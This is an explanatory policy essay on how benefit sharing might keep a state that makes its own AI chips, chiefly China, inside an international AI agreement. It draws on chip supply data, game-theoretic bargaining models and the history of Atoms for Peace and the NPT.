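# Using shared benefits to keep a state that makes its own chips inside an AI agreement

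## Why offer benefits to a state that can make its own chips?

An AI agreement between states limits how they develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. It might cap the computation used to build a new system, or require every member to test its most capable systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have no such agreement with each other.

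As in arms control, a member of an AI agreement may come to think that it would do better outside. Most proposals rely on the threat of cutting off its supply of chips. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, a handful of firms in a few allied countries make the best ones, and their governments can block sales to a state that breaks the rules. Withholding a good to make a state comply is called denial, and it works only on states that need to buy the good. China is spending heavily so that it will no longer need to buy chips. If it succeeds, the other members will need to give it another reason to stay. One possibility is an inducement, a benefit that a state receives on condition that it joins, complies and remains a member. The state that supplies the benefit is the provider, and the state that receives it is the recipient.

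### How withholding chips could enforce an agreement

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations over data. Each use of the trained model, called inference, takes further calculation. Compute is the processing power for both. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that more compute in training generally yields a more capable model, and that more compute during inference improves answers to mathematical and reasoning problems. It puts the compute cost of training at about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, now takes tens of thousands of AI chips.

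The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones. When O'Keefe (2024) wrote *Chips for Peace*, TSMC in Taiwan fabricated 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. By his count, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the whole supply chain.

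Suppose these countries agree to sell only to states that accept limits on AI. A state that refuses cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model. A state that joins and then cheats can be expelled and lose its supply. It keeps the chips already in its data centres, so the penalty is mild at first and grows as those chips age and other states install better ones. The suppliers also know roughly how many chips they have sold to each state, which gives inspectors a first estimate of what that state could be running.

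Washington already practises denial against China, for its own reasons and outside any agreement. It restricts sales of the best AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make them, and a rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent such chips in data centres abroad. Even so, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank cited in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. These figures count against denial as a tool, because China has obtained a great deal despite the controls, but they also show how much it still relies on foreign chips.

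### How near China is to chip independence

Chip independence is a state's ability to make enough advanced AI chips for its purposes without foreign supply. A state can be partly independent if it makes few chips, makes weak ones, makes good ones only at very high cost, or relies on foreign suppliers for memory or lithography tools. China's degree of independence differs across these measures.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a useful stand-in for the country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, set its 2026 output beside Nvidia's:

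| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (a chip of 2022) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

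Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses assumptions more generous to Huawei. It still puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei makes up part of the difference by connecting more chips, with 384 in one of its systems and 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack.

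Nvidia's world output is a demanding standard, though, because China has to supply only itself and Huawei is one of several Chinese chipmakers. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 34 percent of the total, and 572,000 from Huawei, 28 percent, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). The bank UBS, which the Hindustan Times article also cites, estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

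That forecast gives the domestic share of the chips Chinese buyers will get, which may be far fewer than they want. Under a perfect embargo the share would be 100 percent, however few chips there were. Eric Xu, Huawei's chief, concedes in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that the company cannot meet demand even inside China. Beijing's own policy also pushes the share up. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington has cleared for sale, were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland in bulk. By turning away chips it could have, Beijing has already accepted a smaller supply for the sake of independence.

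Memory is the tightest constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The three big producers are Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and the United States has barred sales of HBM to China since December 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT is the closest, but reportedly only 20 to 30 percent of its output of a recent type is usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix.

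According to Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000, or a third, depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM, and the remaining half probably use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese memory production is rising quickly, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

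China's memory problem stems from a shortage of chipmaking tools. China cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI thinks its own versions will probably not arrive until after 2030. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, uses older equipment that needs more steps to print fine patterns. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC's newest process scales significantly worse than the leading 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC's current process, which is newer than those, packs about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best. A second Chinese foundry has reportedly started 7-nanometre production, at a few thousand wafers a month.

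Cost is the least serious of these obstacles. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much raw computing speed from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory bandwidth, which matters more for many uses. Those prices leave out the added expense of working with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, although DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has since published tools that make Huawei's chips easier to use. A state that has put hundreds of billions of dollars into semiconductors, as DW reports China has, can afford these extra costs if it thinks making its own chips is important enough.

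*US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes an industry increasingly able to advance without American technology. Until recently Chinese developers kept within about six months of their American counterparts, and the article in the Hindustan Times concedes that the new restrictions "won't work for ever". But those developers kept pace partly by using foreign chips. In 2026 China still lacks HBM in volume, EUV machines, a manufacturing process to match TSMC's, and enough chips of any kind to satisfy its own buyers. On present estimates, the lack of HBM and EUV machines will hold it back for several years, perhaps to the end of the decade. An agreement meant to last longer than that cannot rely on denying China this technology, and one that China signs sooner would have to hold after denial stops working.

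### What is left of Chips for Peace without control of the chips

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal helps show what that change would do, because it is openly built around control of the chip supply. Its name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Second, the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, above all with members in the Global South. Third, all members would cooperate to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, through export controls on chips and cloud computing, security rules for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and perhaps mechanisms inside exported chips that block certain uses.

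Shared benefits compensate members of the agreement for the burdens of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. An international body would set the standards, its experts would inspect members, and members would review one another. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe writes that the power to exclude states from chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement".

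If one member makes its own chips, export controls no longer constrain it, and mechanisms inside exported chips don't affect the chips it makes itself. Expulsion would still deprive it of the other members' software, but not of the means to write its own. Monitoring also becomes less reliable. The state's government could still watch the largest users of cloud computing in its territory, as O'Keefe proposes each government do, but the other members would have no sales records to check its reports against.

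Domestic regulation, inspections, peer review, security for model weights and shared benefits would all remain available if a state made its own chips, because none of them requires control of the chips. But apart from the security that other members give their own weights, these measures bind a state only as long as it wants to take part. Benefits that began as compensation for the burdens of membership would therefore have to become a large part of the state's reason to be a member.

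O'Keefe writes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, his scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". He leaves open what would keep China in once it had joined. The benefits he lists, such as subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash, are aimed mainly at states with little AI industry of their own. He also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute or model weights it had received, so a badly designed benefit could help a state break the limits the benefit was meant to support.

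### What a provider could share

The fullest inventory of possible benefits comes from Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They sort them by the stage of production at which the sharing happens:

- Sharing resources means supplying what goes into an AI system: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train models.
- Sharing access means letting others use finished systems, through applications, through a programming interface that the developer runs, or by publishing a model for anyone to download.
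- Sharing proceeds means passing on money, for instance as cash transfers, as shares in AI companies or through a global fund.

They observe that a provider could make any such benefit conditional on joining a safety agreement. They mostly discuss low- and middle-income countries, and they count China among the states at the frontier. They sketch one case involving rivals, in which a United States far in the lead might offer its competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

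The choice of benefit affects safety. A state that expects a share of the proceeds from AI has less reason to take risks to win the race. Sharing technology can have the opposite effect. In some models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues review, it may bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Benefits also differ in how easily the provider can take them back. The provider can quickly cut off access to a cloud service, but it can't quickly recover chips or model weights that are already in the recipient's data centres.

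Benefits also differ in how much they change the two states' relative power. Benefit sharing, in the narrow sense, leaves it roughly unchanged, as when the recipient gets monitored use of a model a generation or two behind the provider's best. Power sharing shifts it towards the recipient. Examples include unmonitored use of the best model and a vote on how the provider develops the next one. The two overlap, since a large enough payment that the provider could never take back would also shift power towards the recipient.

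A state that gives up little may accept benefits alone. A state asked to halt its own frontier programme probably would not, because it would fear that the provider might later break its word while holding sole control of a powerful technology. A China that made its own chips would be in that position, and it would be able to continue its programme. The provider would then have to offer something closer to power, and that is what it would most regret having given if China left the agreement.

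Three inducements have been proposed to address this difficulty. Access to frontier models would let the recipient use the provider's most capable systems through a service that the provider can monitor and switch off. In joint safety research, scientists from both states would work on keeping advanced AI under human control, a problem that neither state has solved. A compute consortium would give each member a share in computing facilities that the members fund, govern and use together.

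## How large must a benefit be to keep a state from leaving?

To keep a state in the agreement, the benefit must make membership worth at least as much to it as leaving. This requirement is the participation condition, and what the state would have if it left is its outside option. A state that makes its own chips has a better outside option, so the benefit has to be worth more.

### The participation condition

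Suppose a government puts a yearly value on membership, in any unit. As a member, it keeps the AI programme that the agreement allows, worth r, and receives shared benefits worth b. If it left, it would run an unrestrained programme worth u and face penalties of p a year. It would also keep the know-how that other members had shared with it, which it could use for a one-time gain of K.

Later years count for less than the present one. Economists express this with a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain now, and a gain the year after for 81 percent. Added up without end, a yearly gain is worth that gain divided by (1 − d), so 10 a year for ever is worth 100 today. This gives the value of each choice:

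- Staying is worth (r + b) / (1 − d).
- Leaving is worth K + (u − p) / (1 − d).

The state stays if staying is worth at least as much as leaving. Multiply both by (1 − d), solve for b, and the condition is:

b ≥ (u − p − r) + (1 − d)K

The first bracket is what the state would gain each year by leaving, after penalties. The second part converts the one-off value of the know-how into a yearly sum. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition.

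| Illustration, with d = 0.9 | Others can deny chips | State makes its own chips | Own chips, plus know-how to take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained programme (u) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Restrained programme (r) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Penalties (p) | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Know-how (K) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Smallest benefit that keeps the state in (b) | 5 | 35 | 40 |

A small benefit is enough to keep a state in the agreement while the other members can deny it chips. Once they can't, the benefit has to be seven times as large, because a point of benefit must replace each point of penalty lost. The required benefit would rise gradually. A state that makes its own chips but has too little memory for them would still be hurt by losing foreign supply, and if its penalty were 20, a benefit of 20 would keep it in.

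If no signatory can halt another's AI development, the penalty for breaking the agreement could be small. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the great powers would then have little material reason to comply, and that the main deterrent would be damage to a violator's reputation. That damage matters most if the violator still gains from trade with other states, which he considers uncertain.

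Finke also recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. In the illustration, a departing state would take a one-time loss of about 12 from four more months of restraint without any shared benefit. That lowers the yearly benefit needed to keep it in the agreement by only a little more than 1, so notice mainly gives the other members time to react.

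Two of the other terms, u and the discount factor d, depend heavily on what the government believes. u depends on what the other members would do next. A government that expected its departure to set off a dangerous race might put u at 80 instead of 100, which would lower the benefit needed from 35 to 15. The discount factor matters more as K grows. If d were 0.5, the state with know-how worth 50 would need a benefit of 60. A government might give the future that little weight if it expected one side to gain a decisive lead within a few years.

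### What the provider can afford to offer

The provider gains only if the restraint it obtains is worth more than the cost of the benefit plus the expected loss from conversion, which is the recipient's use of the benefit to build the capability that the agreement limits.

Suppose the provider values the recipient's restraint at 45 a year, and each year there is a 5 percent chance of a conversion that would do the provider 200 worth of damage. The expected loss is 10 a year, so the provider can spend up to 35. The state in the last column of the table needs a benefit worth 40, which costs the provider 40 if the benefit is money. No bargain exists, even though the restraint is worth more to the provider than the payment. Under chip denial, the same provider would have needed to offer only 5.

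A deal can become possible again if the benefit is worth more to the recipient than the provider spends on it. If the provider spends only 60 for every 100 the recipient gains, its budget of 35 provides a benefit of about 58, well above the 40 the recipient needs. The two could also loosen the limits. Raising r from 60 to 70 lowers the benefit needed by 10, which helps if the recipient values the extra freedom more than the provider fears it.

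As the recipient becomes more capable and demands more, the provider may also be willing to offer more. The provider gains little from restraint by a state that could never train a frontier model, but a good deal more from restraint by one that could do so on its own chips.

Political scientists have studied the same problem with nuclear weapons. Spaniel uses the term "butter-for-bombs" for agreements in which one state makes concessions so that another will not build the bomb. The first state concedes much of what the second could extract with the weapon, and the second saves the cost of building it. Spaniel argues from formal bargaining models that such deals can last, even though both sides can see the temptation to cheat.

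Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds that a rising state chooses not to build weapons when its rival can credibly threaten preventive war. Between the United States and China, both nuclear-armed, such a threat would be far less credible and far more dangerous, so it is a poor substitute for the control lost when a state makes its own chips.

His other results apply more directly. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a summary of a talk at Stanford, he notes that when a rival is unsure how capable the other state is or what it has already done, the rival's best offer can leave some chance that the state will build anyway. In the illustration, suppose restraint is now worth 70 to the provider, K is zero, and there is a 10 percent chance that the recipient's unrestrained programme is worth 120 instead of 100. An offer of 55 is certain to keep the recipient in and leaves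 the provider 15. An offer of 35 fails one time in ten but leaves the provider 31.5 on average, so a sensible provider would make the smaller offer.

He also finds that raising the cost of building often leaves both sides better off, including the state facing the higher cost, because that cost makes a deal possible. An AI agreement could similarly make an unrestrained programme costly to restart, for instance by limiting how many data centres members keep ready. A restart cost of 50 would cancel out the know-how worth 50 in the table.

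### Members that cheat without leaving

Besides complying fully or leaving openly, a state can remain a member, collect the benefit and break the limits in secret. It then loses the benefit only if the other members find out.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which may arm while the other monitors it. A deal saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war. The monitoring state can offer no more than this saving as a reward, because otherwise it would be better off breaking the deal. The arming state weighs the reward against what it would gain by arming in secret. It risks losing the reward only if the monitoring state detects the programme or the programme succeeds and becomes known.

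Again with invented numbers, suppose a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in a given period. If it does not succeed, the other side has a 20 percent chance of detecting it. The cheating state then has a 28 percent chance of losing its reward, counting both success and detection. Leaving discounting aside, the reward would have to be worth about 50 to outweigh a temptation worth 14. If inspections raised the chance of detection to 70 percent, the chance of losing the reward would rise to 73 percent, and a reward of about 19 would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for a larger benefit.

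Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where a state is weak. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War deals also covered arms that each superpower could monitor by its own means.

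Chip independence makes this trade-off harder for an AI agreement. The other members would have no sales records from which to estimate the state's compute, so they would need access to its factories and data centres, which also hold commercial and military secrets. A state that refused access would need a larger benefit to keep it honest, and that benefit might be more than the provider could provide.

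### Paying with technology or with money

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), is the closest formal treatment of an AI bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In the paper's model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI, and one is ahead. Research may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some point that neither can foresee, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. This ends the race, giving the state that made the discovery a lasting gain and the other a lasting loss.

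Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one piece of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

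Whether the leader and the laggard accept a deal depends on the gap between them, the value of ordinary AI advances and the stakes of the race. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If they are worth more and the stakes are high, a deal may need a moderate gap. With one set of values in the draft, the deal holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race at a gap of one because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader stops sharing at a gap of three or more because it no longer fears being overtaken. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less damaging, with everything else unchanged, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

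By this reasoning, chip independence might make a bargain possible or rule it out. It would make China a more serious competitor, which gives an American government more reason to offer something. But it might also bring China close enough that China would rather compete than make a deal. The model doesn't include chips, and nobody knows how to count "discoveries" between real states, so it can't show which of these applies.

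Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. In some cases it could, and in some cases only money works. But the deal unravels when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. The laggard does no research and receives no technology, so it falls further behind every year, until it can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that in turn and would stop paying earlier still, and so on back to the start, where neither agrees to the deal.

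In a footnote, they mention another form of compensation, which is letting the laggard use the leader's systems through a programming interface without learning how they work. If this access taught the laggard little, it would have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would again fall behind. A state with its own chip industry and AI developers is in a stronger position, since it could return to the race no matter what it had received.

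The technology-sharing deal can hold despite considerable secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The deal still holds under some conditions, such as when accidents are likely or transformative AI is far away, because secret research is then unlikely to be worthwhile for the laggard. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, and the leader shares knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has nothing left to share because of bad luck will look like it is cheating.

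### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

Even if both states accept a bargain, shared technology can raise the risks that the agreement was meant to reduce. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models two states competing to be first to deploy a powerful technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most capable version it can build. A more capable version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The paper uses "enmity" for the harm a state suffers if it loses to its rival, and assumes that a disaster would be worse.

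If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back while it is behind, because a risky deployment isn't worth it. Technology that helps it catch up makes a disaster more likely, because the laggard then has a real chance of winning and begins to take risks. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the same technology makes a disaster less likely, because the laggard takes risks while it is behind and can compete with a safer version once it catches up.

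China is probably closer to the second case. Finke assumes, from recent trends, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and relations between the two governments are generally seen as unfriendly. But nobody has measured enmity in the model's sense, and a shortage of chips might still leave China too weak to gamble. The draft's most robust result is that lower enmity never increases the risk and often reduces it. The draft suggests that trust-building institutions may do more good than attempts to adjust the gap.

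Stafford and colleagues also find that sharing safety research can backfire. In one example, losing to the rival is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If the most capable version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait as well, and if the laggard catches up, both choose a safer version. A safety advance that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy a version they had been avoiding, and the overall risk would rise. Larger advances reduce the overall risk, as do smaller ones when the states would have deployed the most capable version anyway. They conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results can reduce the danger substantially.

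### Five tests of a benefit

These models and the conditions for recipient and provider suggest five tests for any benefit: whether the provider can withhold it, whether it arrives continuously, whether the recipient would find it hard to replicate, whether the recipient would find it hard to convert, and whether its delivery is believable.

A benefit gives a state a reason to stay only if the provider can withhold it from a state that leaves. A benefit the state would keep after leaving adds as much to the value of leaving as to the value of staying. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an example, as is anything a state can buy on the open market. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI's gains quickly by themselves.

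A state that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the cleaner air that the remaining members produce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. Later models mostly give the same result, unless members add side payments or link the treaty to other issues. An agreement between two leading AI states avoids the problem of having many parties, and a benefit it can reserve for members serves as the side payment.

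The provider must also be willing to cut off the benefit. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may not be credible. A provider that would suffer badly from cutting off a benefit may similarly hesitate.

The benefit must arrive continuously, because each year the state weighs only the benefits still to come. A single payment of 400 would not hold the state that needs 40 a year, even though, with d at 0.9, the two are worth the same. Once the state has the money, it compares a restrained programme worth 60 a year with an outside option worth 95 a year plus the know-how, and leaves. Stafford and Trager reject lump-sum payments for the same reason.

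*The recipient would find the benefit hard to replicate.* A benefit is worth only what it adds to what the state can do for itself. If access to a foreign model is worth 40 units to a state with no models of its own, it is worth 10 to a state whose permitted models already do three-quarters of the same work. Chips no longer meet this condition once a state can make enough good ones. Other benefits may become easier to replicate as the recipient learns from what it receives.

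*The benefit would be hard for the recipient to convert to unrestrained AI development.* Conversion improves the recipient's outside option and increases the provider's expected loss. If a benefit worth 10 a year also makes the unrestrained programme worth 10 more, the recipient is as tempted to leave as before and the provider has gained nothing by paying for it. This is a serious concern because some studies find that states that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

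A promised benefit is worth less to a state that doubts it will be delivered. If the state expects to receive the benefit in only four years out of five, a promise of 50 is worth 40 to it. That estimate will depend partly on whether earlier promises were kept. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it began to exceed them as the sanctions tightened.

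The provider must convince the recipient that the benefit will keep coming, while remaining able to withhold it. A recipient would have most confidence in a benefit that the provider could never take back, such as chips already in the recipient's own data centres, but such a benefit would give it no reason to stay. Stafford and Trager get around this by leaving the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. A China that made its own chips would have that ability without any help. It would demand a larger benefit than it does today, but it would also have more reason to believe that the benefit would keep coming.

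## What did Atoms for Peace and Article IV trade, and does AI have an equivalent?

The nearest precedent for using shared technology to keep states in an agreement is nuclear. From the mid-1950s the United States supplied other countries with reactors, uranium and training under Atoms for Peace, on condition that they used none of it for weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended a similar exchange to most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, and Article IV recognised their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The exchange depended on inspectors being able to distinguish peaceful uses from military ones, which may not be possible with AI.

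### Eisenhower's offer

The United States at first tried to deny nuclear technology to other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the government from sharing its nuclear knowledge even with Britain, its wartime partner. That year Washington also presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to an account cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. Washington kept promoting the plan after 1949, although *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (NuclearPolicy101, 2021) notes that the Soviet bomb had removed most of its technical basis.

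President Dwight Eisenhower took a different approach in his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He conceded that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge several nations had "will eventually be shared by others, possibly all others" (Eisenhower, 1953). He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissionable material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and generating electricity in regions short of power.

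Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to contribute material they could otherwise have used in bombs, but he asked almost nothing of the states that would receive it. He also postponed the question of inspection, and saw it as a virtue of the plan that governments could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that any worldwide inspection system would cause.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set the conditions on recipients. It allowed the United States to export reactors and fuel to any government that first signed a cooperation agreement under Section 123 and guaranteed that it would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. Section 123 still applies, and the United States has kept the power to withhold these exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), the United States needs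 such an agreement before it can export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel, Congress reviews each agreement, and the Act sets criteria for ending cooperation.

The IAEA, which Eisenhower had proposed, began work in 1957. It checks recipients through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency never became the bank of nuclear material he had described. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, but the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20.

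The United States preferred to deal with each recipient directly, which gave it more control. According to *The nuclear nation and the German question*, American officials controlled nuclear activity in West Germany so tightly that they undercut their own claim that reactors were only for peaceful use. A history by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists Soviet advances in weapons and growing commercial competition from Canada and Britain among the motives for the programme. It also describes the IAEA as a neutral source of help that many developing countries came to prefer.

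### What the recipients received

Under the standard research agreement, the United States leased a partner up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, and the partner returned the used fuel. Turkey signed first, in June 1955, and more than two dozen governments followed within months. The United States also contributed up to $350,000 towards a partner's first research reactor, about half the cost. In 1954 Eisenhower had set aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for research reactors abroad. In 1956 he set aside 20 tonnes for sale or lease abroad, for power reactors as well as research reactors. In 1996 the United States offered to take back used research fuel of American origin from reactors in 41 countries.

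Training and information were as important as the hardware. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers in 1955, and by 1974 more than 1,100 scientists and engineers from India alone had trained at American laboratories. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than a thousand papers, many on work that governments had previously kept secret.

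Fuel supplies gave a recipient a much stronger reason to keep its promises than training did. A reactor needs new fuel at regular intervals, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries. But a supplier can't take back what it has taught a country's engineers, and some recipients, India first among them, used that knowledge to work towards a bomb.

### The exchange in the NPT

By the early 1960s, American and Soviet officials both feared that dozens of states would soon have nuclear weapons, but they disagreed over West Germany. NATO was considering arrangements that might have given the Germans a share in controlling nuclear weapons, and Moscow would not accept this. Between 1964 and 1966, the superpowers reached an understanding that kept West Germany from an independent nuclear capability. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls it the often overlooked agreement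 that made the NPT possible. Each superpower gained mainly the other's help in keeping nuclear weapons from third states, which required no transfer of technology.

The treaty divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In Article I they promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other members take on the duties in Articles II and III.

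- Under Article II, they agree not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, wherever it came from. All members also agree to export nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to produce it, only under safeguards.
- Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They also promise to help one another through "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".
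- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons regard this as the unpaid part of the price.
- Article X allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Article III of the NPT goes much further than Eisenhower's speech or the early bilateral agreements. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on their whole civilian nuclear programme, including anything they built themselves, while recipients in the 1950s accepted checks only on what the United States had supplied. An AI agreement would need similarly broad checks to cover the chips a state makes itself.

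Article IV gives much less than this in material terms. It sets no quantities or prices and does not require any supplier to sell any particular item. For about two decades it also did little to reserve trade for members. Exporters kept selling reactors to states outside the treaty if those states put the imported plants under safeguards. In 1992 the main exporters agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, but in 2008 they made an exception for India, which has never joined the treaty. A state could therefore get much of the benefit without the restraint, so the benefit was a weak reason to join or stay.

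### The dispute over enrichment and reprocessing

Article IV doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that make reactor fuel and can also make bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel.

The text of Article IV strongly supports states that claim a right to both. It covers "production" and applies to all members "without discrimination", and its only stated limit is conformity with Articles I and II, which concern weapons. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. NPT review conferences have since declared that members should respect one another's choices about the fuel cycle.

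The United States answers that a general right to peaceful nuclear energy is not a right to any particular technology. A state can run reactors on imported fuel, and a plant that brings it within weeks of a bomb defeats the purpose of Article II even if inspectors visit every day. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have working plants. Many governments objected that the treaty already privileged one group of states and that this would privilege a second.

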